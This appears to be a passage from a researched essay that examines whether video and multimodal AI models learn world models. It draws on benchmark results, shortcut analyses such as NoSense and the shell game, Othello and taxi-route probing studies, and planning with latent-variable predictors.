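Spiegel offers another explanation for weak transfer in his essay in The Gradient. He argues that putting pictures and words into one shared representation space doesn't give them a common meaning, because the meaning of a list of numbers lies in what the decoders, the parts that turn it into text, images or movements, do with it. If each decoder has its own training goal, meaning is split among them and may not be consistent. The model would then lack a single concept of a knot that it could use to describe, draw and untie one.

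He proposes instead a machine that sees and acts from the beginning. It would use one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He expects this to be less efficient but more flexible. He also thinks the split between text and images explains some odd failures, such as models that can't count the letters in a word because they can't see what they are writing.

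Natively multimodal models allow a partial test. Tong and colleagues trained one with 256 experts in each layer and let it learn which to use. Most experts came to specialize in text, with more visual and mixed ones in the later layers. This specialization emerged from the data, much as Spiegel wanted. The model used nearly the same experts to understand images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

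On the other hand, giving text and images separate feed-forward layers improved performance on both, lowering perplexity on text from 15.9 to 15.1. This result goes against Spiegel's view that such built-in divisions hold models back, though it comes from a small model and covers only these measures.

BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have separate routes for understanding and generating images, fit his description better. Zhang and colleagues found that the generation route stores spatial information along a single direction, and that removing this direction specifically harms spatial reasoning. The understanding route also contains spatial information, but it is mixed with other information, so the same model holds similar knowledge in two forms.

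These results weaken the claim that joining modalities must scatter meaning, since the amount of scattering depends on the model's design. They don't test Spiegel's alternative, because none of these models learned by acting. Even the model that Tong and colleagues trained from scratch uses a ready-made encoder and separate outputs for text and images.

### Generating a video before answering

Video can also help a model while it is answering a question, even if training on video didn't improve its reasoning. A person might solve a sliding-box puzzle by picturing the moves, and a language model can do something similar using a video generator.

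*World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set shows a maze or a Sokoban puzzle, in which a player pushes boxes to their targets, and includes questions such as how many turns or pushes the solution takes. The second set shows a frame from a real video, just before something happens, and includes questions about the physical outcome, such as which objects will touch first.

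Simply connecting a video generator didn't work well. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash could choose whether to use one on the puzzles, it often didn't, even when a video would have helped. When Zhou and colleagues forced it to use one every time, accuracy didn't reliably improve and sometimes fell, because the model accepted videos that looked plausible but were wrong. For example, a clip in which a box slides through a wall would lead to the wrong number of pushes.

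They therefore trained a model to decide whether to generate a video, write the prompt, check the result and choose how much to rely on it, with up to three attempts per question. During training, an evaluator with access to the real outcome scored these decisions. The trained model beat the baseline by 10.5 percentage points on the puzzles and 10.8 on the real scenes. Some of this gain may come from practice, since the training included about 4,000 questions of each type, and for the puzzles the video generator was also trained on similar mazes and boxes.

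## What video understanding tests measure

When developers say that a model understands video, they usually mean that it answers questions about videos correctly. According to P5, handling video well requires a model of how the world works. If P5 is true, a high score on these questions should be a sign that a network has learned one. The inference fails if the network can get the answers more easily, such as by recognizing an object in a single frame or guessing from the wording of the question.

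### Scores in late 2026

The strongest models have little room left to improve on the broadest tests. According to Epoch AI, Video-MME has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, which total about 254 hours and cover knowledge, films, sports and everyday life. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 84.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 89.5 percent for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026. VideoMMMU has 900 questions about 300 videos in fields such as medicine and engineering, and some require a model to apply what a video taught. LLM Stats, a similar site, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first on that test with 87.6 percent.

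Scores are lower on VSI-Bench, where a model watches a video of a walk through an indoor space and must say how many chairs there are, how far apart two objects are, or how to get from one to another. *Space-X* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.1 percent on its own and 66.4 percent inside an agent system that picks out the relevant stretches of video and keeps a record of the objects in them. The system helped most with planning routes (from 53.1 to 87.5 percent) and with the order in which objects appear (from 59.2 to 87.3 percent). Scores for distances rose less, from 30.4 to 40.0 percent, and scores for object sizes did not improve. Much of the model's weakness was therefore in keeping track of what the video had shown. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports a gain from 59.8 to 61.4 percent with a different method that needs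 no extra training.

People do much better than models on *GST-Bench* (2026), a newer spatial test that requires combining the views in a video into one overall layout. People averaged 79.1 percent, while the best of 22 models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 42.7. But when the task was to estimate how far away something was, people scored only about 41 percent, and the best model roughly matched them.

### The same questions without the video

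Yang, Huang and colleagues looked for easier ways to get the answers in *Cambrian-S* (2025), a project at New York University and Stanford whose authors include LeCun and the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. They took a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned only from text and still images, and gave it the same questions under four conditions: with 32 frames of the video, with only the middle frame, with written captions of the 32 frames, and with no visual information at all. These are the scores in percent:

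| Test | Guessing | Question only | One frame | 32 frames | Captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0 | 31.2 | 41.6 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| VideoMMMU | 14.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 31.9 | 40.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 31.9 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 25.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Perception Test | 33.3 | 40.7 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| MVBench | 27.3 | 19.6 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 47.7 |
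| HourVideo | 20.0 | 24.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Tomato | 22.0 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 18.9 | 16.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 34.0 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 21.8 |

On the first five tests, captions worked at least as well as frames. On LongVideoBench, the model scored 42.5 percent from the questions alone, and 32 frames added only 9 points. On Video-MME, a single frame accounted for more than half of the model's lead over guessing. Frames clearly beat captions only on MVBench and, by a few points, on VSI-Bench. On VSI-Bench, the model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

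The captions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may well detect more in a frame than the model under test. The comparison therefore shows only that the tested model can usually still answer correctly when another model describes the frames in words. The questions may still require vision. The comparison also provides little evidence about the hardest questions, since a model that gets 55 percent of Video-MME right can't be used to determine what a score of 89.5 requires. Still, captions don't record how things moved between frames. If captions are enough to answer a question, a correct answer is evidence of recognition and general knowledge, but hardly any evidence that a network could predict what would happen next.

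### A ladder from naming to predicting

Yang and colleagues arrange the abilities they care about in stages:

- Stage 0 is reasoning about text alone.
- Stage 1 is naming what is in view: objects, their properties and their relations.
- Stage 2 is following a continuous stream, remembering it and responding to events as they happen.
- Stage 3 is treating video as a view of a three-dimensional world, and working out where things are and how their arrangement changes.
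- Stage 4 is predicting what comes next, and using surprise at a wrong prediction to decide what to notice and remember.

They call the fourth and last stage predictive world modeling, and the whole sequence "spatial supersensing". In their view, most tests cover only the lowest stages, VSI-Bench reaches the third, and no existing test properly covers the fourth.

The order comes from theories of human perception, and the diagnostic does not show that a machine has to follow it. A test with a prediction task suggests that it might not have to. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right continuation of a video 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing. On a two-choice task about distorted causes and effects, it scored only 58 percent, while people again scored 80. However, choosing among four continuations is much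 easier than producing one, and a model can rule out some of them by appearance.

### Hours of room tours

To test the upper stages, Yang and colleagues built VSI-SUPER, which has two tasks. For the recall task, annotators used an image editor to insert an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a video tour of a home. The researchers then spliced this tour together with others to make videos of ten minutes to four hours. The model must choose from four answers the order in which the object appeared in the four places. For the counting task, the researchers joined room tours into videos of up to two hours, and the model must count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs. The counting task is scored by mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for a close number and none for a number that is off by half or more.

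Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.5 percent on Video-MME, but on one-hour videos it scored 41.5 percent for recall and 10.9 for counting. Its counts stayed low no matter how many objects there were. Two-hour videos exceeded its million-token limit.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether models had simply seen too few examples of spatial questions. They generated about 590,000 questions with answers, mostly from videos and images that already had recorded object positions. A version of their model with general video training had scored 35.7 percent on VSI-Bench, and the finished Cambrian-S scored 67.5 percent, 16 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on the spatial questions alone raised the VSI-Bench score even more but lowered other scores (Video-MME fell from 62.6 to 54.1), so they mixed in general video.

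Part of this gain may come from learning which answers are typical. Always giving the most common number scores 62.1 percent on the counting questions in VSI-Bench, compared with 43.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73.2 for Cambrian-S. On a version of the test that removes such shortcuts, Cambrian-S fell to 59.9 percent and its lead over Gemini shrank to 11 points. Training also helped with a kind of question that wasn't in the training data, though less than with the kinds that were. In an experiment with the same data, which had no route planning questions, the route planning score rose by 12 points, while scores on the other seven kinds of question rose by 24 to 55.

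The model still failed on VSI-SUPER. At one frame a second, its recall score fell from 38.3 percent on ten-minute videos to 6.0 percent on one-hour videos and zero on longer ones. Its counting score was 0.6 percent at ten minutes and zero on anything longer. Yang and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models can't be enough on their own. They argued that length wasn't the whole problem, because the model did badly even on ten-minute videos, which fit into its context window. But ten minutes of video makes 38,400 tokens at the 64 tokens a frame used in training, and no training sequence had more than 16,384. The experiment shows that training on many questions about short clips doesn't prepare a model for long videos, but it didn't test the effect of training on long ones.

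### Using surprise to organize a video

The proposed solution was to have the model predict. Yang and colleagues added a small network that predicts the latent representation of the next frame, one second ahead, and trained it together with the rest. When the real frame arrives, the program measures how far the prediction p was from the frame's actual representation z:

surprise = 1 − (p · z) / (|p| |z|)

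Surprise is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A slow pan across a wall produces little surprise, while a teddy bear in a bathtub or a cut to another room produces a lot.

For recall, the program compresses unsurprising frames to half their size before storing them. When its memory is full, it merges or drops the least surprising frames. To answer a question, it retrieves the stored frames that best match it. With this method, accuracy stayed fairly stable as the videos got longer, and memory use stopped growing. But at one hour the program scored 40.0 percent, no better than Gemini, and its advantage was on videos that Gemini couldn't process.

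For counting, the program treats a very surprising frame as the start of a new scene. When a scene ends, it counts the objects in that scene and clears its buffer, and it adds up the counts at the end. This raised the score on ten-minute videos to about 42 percent. When the program had to keep a running count, it scored 38 percent on ten-minute videos and about 28 percent on two-hour ones, while commercial assistants for live video scored below 15 percent. In both tasks, prediction error worked better than a simpler measure of how much each frame differs from the one before.

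### Solving the recall task one frame at a time

Within weeks, a group in Tübingen showed that the recall task needs none of this. Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, built a program called NoSense around SigLIP 2, an encoder that places pictures and phrases in a shared space so that matching ones end up close together. It works as follows:

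1. Encode each frame separately and compare it with the name of the odd object.
2. Keep the four frames that match best, in their original order.
3. Compare each of the four with phrases that combine the object with each possible place, such as a teddy bear and a bathtub.
4. For each of the four answers, add up how well its places match the frames in that order, and choose the answer with the highest total.

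NoSense has no language model, no map of the rooms and no prediction. It knows nothing about time except which of four pictures came first. These are its recall scores in percent:

| Method | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S with surprise-based memory | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| NoSense | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| NoSense, comparing frames with the whole question | 90.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 |

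NoSense still scored about 95 percent on four-hour videos. Udandarao and colleagues point out that the surprise-based method has the same main parts as NoSense: an encoder, a small memory and a search guided by the question. That method's better recall could therefore come mostly from the search rather than from any understanding of space.

They published a reply from Yang and colleagues, who accepted the experiments but not the conclusion. Yang and colleagues compared the recall task to hiding a sentence in a long document to test a language model's memory. They argued that a search function can find the sentence, but that doesn't make the test useless for language models. They also said that a model is supposed to watch without knowing the question, as people do, whereas NoSense uses the question to decide which frames to keep.

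That second point is fair, but it wouldn't protect the test for long. A four-hour video at one frame a second has 14,400 frames, and a program could easily store a short list of numbers for each and search them when the question is asked. The comparison with the hidden sentence also justifies the task only as a test of memory over long stretches, whereas Yang and colleagues had introduced it as a test that calls for a predictive model of the world.

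### Counting the same chairs again

A more basic problem with the counting method is that it fails when a video returns to the same rooms. Udandarao and colleagues joined ten-minute videos to copies of themselves, which doesn't change the correct count because no new objects appear. With two extra copies, Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0 to 3.6 percent, and with five it fell to zero. It did far better on ordinary videos of the same length, so length didn't cause the drop.

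The counts grew in proportion to the number of copies. If the method finds ten chairs on the first tour, it reports about thirty after the third, because it clears its buffer at every cut and cannot recognize a room it has already covered. This didn't hurt its results in the original test, where the camera never returned to a room. The zero is partly due to the scoring, which gives no credit for a count two or three times too high, but a method with any lasting record of the rooms wouldn't make this mistake.

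Yang and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and said they had left out repeated scenes on purpose, because repeats make a general solution much harder to find. They said a later version should probably include them. Udandarao and colleagues want every such test to include changes that don't affect the right answer, such as repeated scenes or a different playback speed.

The rebuttal removes evidence that models need a world model but provides no evidence that they don't. The best method for recall makes no predictions. In the counting task, prediction error mainly helped find where one clip ended and the next began, which doesn't require knowing how rooms or objects behave. Neither result supports P5. But a lasting internal map would solve the repeated tours, and the rebuttal offers no simple trick for them. Udandarao and colleagues also studied only one family of tests and one main method.

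Some current models can recognize a place when a video returns to it. *KilometerVision* (2026), which tests spatial understanding over long distances, includes questions about whether the route in a video returns to an earlier point. People often missed the return, and two models did better than people on these questions, although people scored 71.3 percent on the test as a whole. Counting objects correctly across such a return is harder, because a model must also work out which ones it has already counted.

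### The shell game

The shell game is a much simpler test of the same kind of record-keeping. Someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps the cups, two at a time. *MET-Bench* (2025) treats it as the tracking of a hidden state, where the state is the number of the cup with the ball. If pₜ is the ball's position after swap t, and σₜ is the rule for that swap, then

pₜ = σₜ(pₜ₋₁)

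Suppose the ball starts under the left cup. If the left and middle cups change places, and then the middle and right cups, the ball ends up on the right. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. The last frame looks the same either way, so a model has to identify every swap correctly and apply them in order.

Some video tests include shell games, but a model can often solve them without following the cups as they move. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) found that some cups in the Perception Test's cup games were transparent or looked different from the others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 percent on the full dataset. On the 65 videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

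They then made 100 short animations of cup and card games with five swaps each. Every model they tried did about as well as guessing. Most could locate the ball when the cups stayed still, but accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Gemini wrote a plausible list of swaps and followed it logically, but the list didn't match the video.

*Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of videos. Its test, VSTAT, has 834 clips and 1,500 questions, such as how many pages someone turned, what word someone typed, or which basketball player took which shot. People scored 90.5 percent, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 44 percent. Having models reason more before answering didn't help.

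To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took three simple animated tasks, including a rolling die, and described every event in writing. The best models made no mistakes when given these descriptions, but when given the videos they did no better than guessing once a clip lasted more than ten seconds. Slowing the clips so that no event fell between frames raised Gemini's score only from 51.4 to 53.6 percent. The researchers also compared Gemini's written reasoning with the videos and found that more than half of its errors came from misidentifying an event. In one shell game, it reported a swap of the left and right cups when the person had swapped the center and right ones. Later in the same game, it correctly identified a swap and which of the two cups held the ball, but didn't update the ball's position. Errors of this second kind were much rarer than misidentified events. Coding agents, which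 could write programs to analyze a video, did no better than about chance on a small sample.

The newest models have changed the picture for short games. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, published results in November for animated cup games and for games in which each swap is a separate still image. These are some of the scores in percent, where guessing gives 33.3:

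| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Images, 10 swaps | Images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, immediate answer | 30.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84.0 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100 | 37.0 | 91.6 | 38.0 |
| The same model with recurrence | 100 | 91.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |

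Eight months after Liu and Lee's results, two general models could solve most short games if they wrote out the ball's position as they went. GPT-6 Sol did better with 50 swaps in still images than with five in a video, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that seeing the events is harder than keeping track of them. Claude's results are harder to explain, because it scored 96 percent after five swaps but only 34 percent after 16. If it misread each swap with the same small probability, it would have scored about 88 percent after 16, so something other than a steady accumulation of errors must go wrong in longer games.

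### Why an immediate answer fails

A network that answers at once must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. Liu and Lee proved that, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, such a network can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit because each step goes back into the network as new input. Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, an open model that can already follow objects, to write down the ball's coordinates every half second before answering. Three hundred written examples and three minutes of training raised its accuracy from about chance to 91 percent.

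The proof doesn't cover games with three cups, but Ye and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from each layer of their game-trained Qwen model. With about every two additional swaps, the position first became readable one attention layer deeper, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left. A layer normally uses its own inputs from earlier frames, but in their recurrent version it uses its outputs from those frames instead, so the result of one swap is available in the same layer for the next. After training on games with at most 30 swaps, the recurrent version scored 84 percent on games with 100 swaps.

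The recurrent model scored lower than the ordinary one on the Perception Test as a whole, 76.7 percent against 78.5. It was better at questions about the state of things after an action, but almost 8 points worse at putting events in order, apparently because each new state overwrites details of earlier ones.

Handling video well in the shell game requires a small part of what P5 describes, namely a record of something out of sight and a rule for how events change it. But the record has only three possible values, and a language model can keep it in writing. The game also gives some reason to doubt P6, the premise that watching is enough. During training, Ye and colleagues gave the network the ball's position after every small group of frames. Without these labels, even the recurrent version did no better than guessing. Liu and Lee got a similar result when they trained another model on 500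 videos with only the final answers. Infants learn to track hidden objects without such labels, and ordinary video doesn't come with them either.

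## What critics mean by a world model

Critics of the multimodal path want a network that can keep track of the world in general, not just one hidden ball as in the shell game, and work out what an action would change. They call this a world model. Many people who build other kinds of systems, including some who build video generators, also use the term for what they build.

The idea is older than AI. According to JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people have internal models that predict the consequences of their actions. Since the 1950s, control engineers have used equations to calculate a machine's next state from its present state and a possible action. In a survey, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an early neural version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future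 inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha showed that a network could learn a compressed version of an environment and how it changes, and that an agent could then do all its learning inside the resulting simulation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) put such a model at the center of a design for machines that learn and plan as animals do.

The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik objects to the term "world model". Gu (2026), in slides for a Stanford course, quotes him as saying that control theorists already had a good term, "dynamics model", and that the new one has caused confusion about which definition people mean.

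### Three predictors that share the name

Suppose a video shows a hand starting to push a glass toward the edge of a table. The simplest kind of world model predicts the next frame from the frames so far:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that such a predictor averages over whatever people did in the training videos. Written out, the formula becomes

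p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σₐ π(a | x₁, …, xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a)

where π says how often people in the videos took action a at such a moment. If the hand stopped in time in 80 percent of similar clips, the predictor should give the glass about an 80 percent chance of staying on the table. That is a good forecast of a typical video. It doesn't tell a robot what will happen if the robot keeps pushing.

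The second kind takes the action as an extra input:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

A video model that takes actions as input can predict one future for a hand that stops and another for a hand that keeps pushing. Developers need recordings of actions to train it in the ordinary way, and most video lacks them. The model must still predict the whole picture, including reflections in glass.

The third kind predicts a latent representation of the scene instead of the picture:

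sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

Here s is the state, a is the action and z stands for whatever the network can't know. For the glass, s could include its speed and distance from the edge but leave out the reflections. How slippery the table is could be part of z, since a camera may not show it. Each value of z gives one possible outcome, so the model can predict several distinct futures. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that a network that has to give a single picture tends to produce a blurry average of them.

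Leaving out details is risky, because a network could predict its own representations perfectly by making them all identical. Zhu therefore calls a representation "control sufficient" only if an agent using it can do as well as one with the full history. Which details matter then depends on the task. The color of the glass usually doesn't matter, but the amount of water in it does if the robot has to keep the table dry.

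LeCun now accepts only the third kind. In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he defined a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention in an abstract representation. He also said that world models should not be simulators or video generation systems. His 2022 paper used a looser definition. It called the world model "a kind of 'simulator'" of the relevant aspects of the world, and allowed it to predict how things change by themselves as well as what actions do. Zhu uses a broader definition that covers all three kinds.

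What P6, the premise that watching is enough, means depends on the definition of a world model. P6 is almost trivial under the broad definition, since anyone can train a frame predictor on video alone. Under the strict one, it means that a network can learn what its own actions would do just by watching, which is much harder to believe.

### Planning by trying out actions in the model

A model that takes actions as input can be used for planning. In LeCun's 2022 design, the program estimates the current state and proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost function scores them. The program keeps adjusting the actions to lower the cost until it finds a good sequence. Then it carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and starts again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. The main difference in LeCun's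 design is that the model is a neural network learned from data.

If the task is to reach a particular goal, the cost can simply be the distance D between the last predicted state and the goal:

choose a₀, …, a_T₋₁ to minimize D(s_T, s_goal)

The second kind of predictor can plan the same way, by comparing predicted pictures with a picture of the goal, but the first kind can't because it has no actions to vary.

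Suppose the glass stands 30 centimeters from the edge, and a robot wants to slide it 25 centimeters toward someone on that side. By ordinary physics, a glass that leaves the hand at speed v slides a distance of v² / (2μg), where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and μ measures the friction. A learned model would have to get something close to this relation from data. The robot considers four pushes:

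| Speed of the push | Distance if μ = 0.3 | Distance if μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 11 cm | 16 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 17 cm | 26 cm |
| 1.2 m/s | 24 cm | falls off |
| 1.4 m/s | falls off | falls off |

If the robot is sure that μ is 0.3, the best push is 1.2 meters per second. If the table might be more slippery, 1.0 is better because the glass stays on the table either way. The model needs z because a planner that considered only the most likely outcome would sometimes break the glass. The robot searches inside the model, so it can find this out without breaking any glasses, whereas learning by trial and error could break many.

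LeCun contrasts planning with a policy, which goes directly from a situation to an action. In the Brown slides he says that agents built on language models use a policy and cannot imagine what an action would do. But his own 2022 design also includes a policy. Planning is slow, so the agent trains a policy to copy the actions that planning produced, much as a driver learns to use the clutch without thinking about it.

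### If someone had caught the glass

Now suppose the robot pushes at 1.2 meters per second and the glass falls and breaks. What would have happened if someone had caught it?

A frame predictor has no input for asking what would have happened if someone had caught the glass. Someone could edit a catching hand into the last frames and let the predictor continue, but the result would be a plausible clip of a hand and a glass, not necessarily what would have happened to this one. A predictor that takes actions as input can return to the moment before the fall, add the catch and predict again, but it doesn't use what the fall revealed about this particular table.

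A model with z can take the fall into account. The program first works out which values of z fit what happened. Since the glass went over the edge, μ must have been below about 0.24. The program then changes the action, keeps z the same and runs the model again. This makes little difference to whether a catch would have saved the glass, because a caught glass survives on any table, but it matters for whether a gentler push would have been safe. With μ at 0.2, a push of 1.0 meter per second would have left the glass just short of the edge.

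Even a perfect predictor can get such questions wrong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that a model of how states follow actions needs further assumptions about structure before it can answer them. Suppose half of all glasses break when they fall, whether to the left or the right of the table. In one model, half of all glasses are weak and break on either side. In another, every glass has an even chance of breaking. Both models make the same forecasts. But if a glass has just broken on the left, it would also have broken on the right under the first model, while under the second it would have had an even chance. No number of recorded falls can show which model is correct, because each glass falls only once.

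A language model has no camera or robot arm, but it will say that the glass would probably have survived the catch. As Zhu points out, text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict the next word also practices predicting what actions lead to. A language model can also do the calculation if it is given the speed, distance and friction in words, though getting those numbers from the scene is harder for it, as the shell game showed. The right answer about the glass therefore doesn't establish whether the system has a world model, so researchers have looked inside networks, starting with ones simple enough to check.

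### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "D6" or "E3", with each playable square as one token. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. After training on 20 million random games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

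Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, by excluding one of the four possible openings, the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on a network with random weights. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a changed disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, which shows that the network used the board information and didn't merely contain it.

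The first probes had to be fairly complicated, because a simple linear probe was wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the network records discs as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe can read the board if it uses those labels instead of black and white.

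So a network that only predicts the next token can build up a record of a hidden state. It is less clear whether it has learned the rules of Othello. Researchers who later examined such a network neuron by neuron found what looked like a large collection of partial rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, and other neurons correct it when it is wrong. The neuron's rule works only in that part of the board, while the real rule applies everywhere and can be stated in one sentence.

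This may be for the same reason that immediate answers failed in the shell game. An ordinary network can't update the board it worked out after the previous move, so applying many rough rules at once may be the best it can do in eight layers.

Other networks do more than apply rules of thumb. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. But unlike the Othello network, which learned only which moves were legal, Leela learned to win games.

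### Good directions from an incoherent map

An untidy bundle of partial rules is a problem mainly in situations where it gives the wrong answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such situations. They first showed why a high rate of legal predictions proves little. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, where a move is illegal only when its column is full, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

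They proposed two better tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

To test this on a more realistic map, they worked out routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides and trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections. A network trained on shortest routes did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all its turns were legal, 97 percent of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91 percent of the time. But when two routes led to the same place, the network usually allowed different continuations after each.

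Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on the networks, replacing some of the turns they chose with other legal ones. These are the percentages of trips that still reached their destination by a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
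| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a detour, about a third of trips will have at least one. About a third of trips failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a trip fail in most cases.

The last row is at least as important, because it shows that networks of the same type, also trained to predict the next turn, coped with detours when they had learned from random wandering. That network had the most data, but the network in the middle row was just as large and had ten times as many routes as the first, and it did worse than the first. A driver who always takes the shortest route never learns how to recover from a wrong turn. The same was true of Othello, where a network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves and one trained on championship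 games failed immediately. So next-token prediction can produce a fairly robust model if the data includes the results of many different actions, including bad ones. Even so, when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the wandering network's routes, the map included impossible streets.

A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), studied planets instead of streets. It describes a network that predicted orbits accurately. When the researchers trained it further, using only a little data, to predict the force on a planet, its answers followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this with the history of astronomy, in which Kepler described the shapes of the orbits and Newton later explained them. It notes that 20 billion tokens of training data hadn't been enough to take the network from Kepler's description to Newton's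 explanation.

### Asking vision-language models what an action would do

The internals of large commercial models are harder to inspect, so researchers mostly test these models by asking them questions. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the strict definition than most tests of video understanding, because many of its questions specify an action. A model might see a robot arm and a block and have to choose the picture that shows the result of a push. The researchers used simulators to generate the wrong answers, applying either a different action to the same scene or the same action to a slightly different scene. A model therefore can't succeed just by picking the most realistic picture.

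The best of the models that took the full test averaged 47.5 percent on the prediction tasks. The top score was 43.8 percent on navigation in several steps, where people scored 90, and 40.2 percent on collisions between several objects, where people scored 84. Gao and colleagues tested newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on a smaller sample. These scored 81 to 85 percent at predicting the view from a moving car, compared with 60 for GPT-4o and 98 for people.

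To check whether the models failed because they had misread the scene, Gao and colleagues also looked at only the questions for which a model had described the starting situation correctly. Accuracy changed by between −1 and +4 percentage points, so most of the errors came from the prediction. In the shell game and similar tests, by contrast, the models mainly misread what happened, possibly because a swap of cups is hard to see but easy to reason about, while a collision is easy to see but hard to reason about.

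The scores show that a model could be very good at describing pictures in 2025 without being able to predict the results of simple actions. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so this may no longer be true.

### A proof that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment. They reasoned from what such an agent can do, rather than searching a network for a world model.

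The proof concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state, then another, and n is the largest number of steps. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

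|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot will give a plastic cup 100 identical pushes, and it can aim for the cup to fall off the table either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows whether the probability of a fall is above or below about 30 percent. By moving the threshold, the questioner can narrow down the probability without the agent ever stating a prediction.

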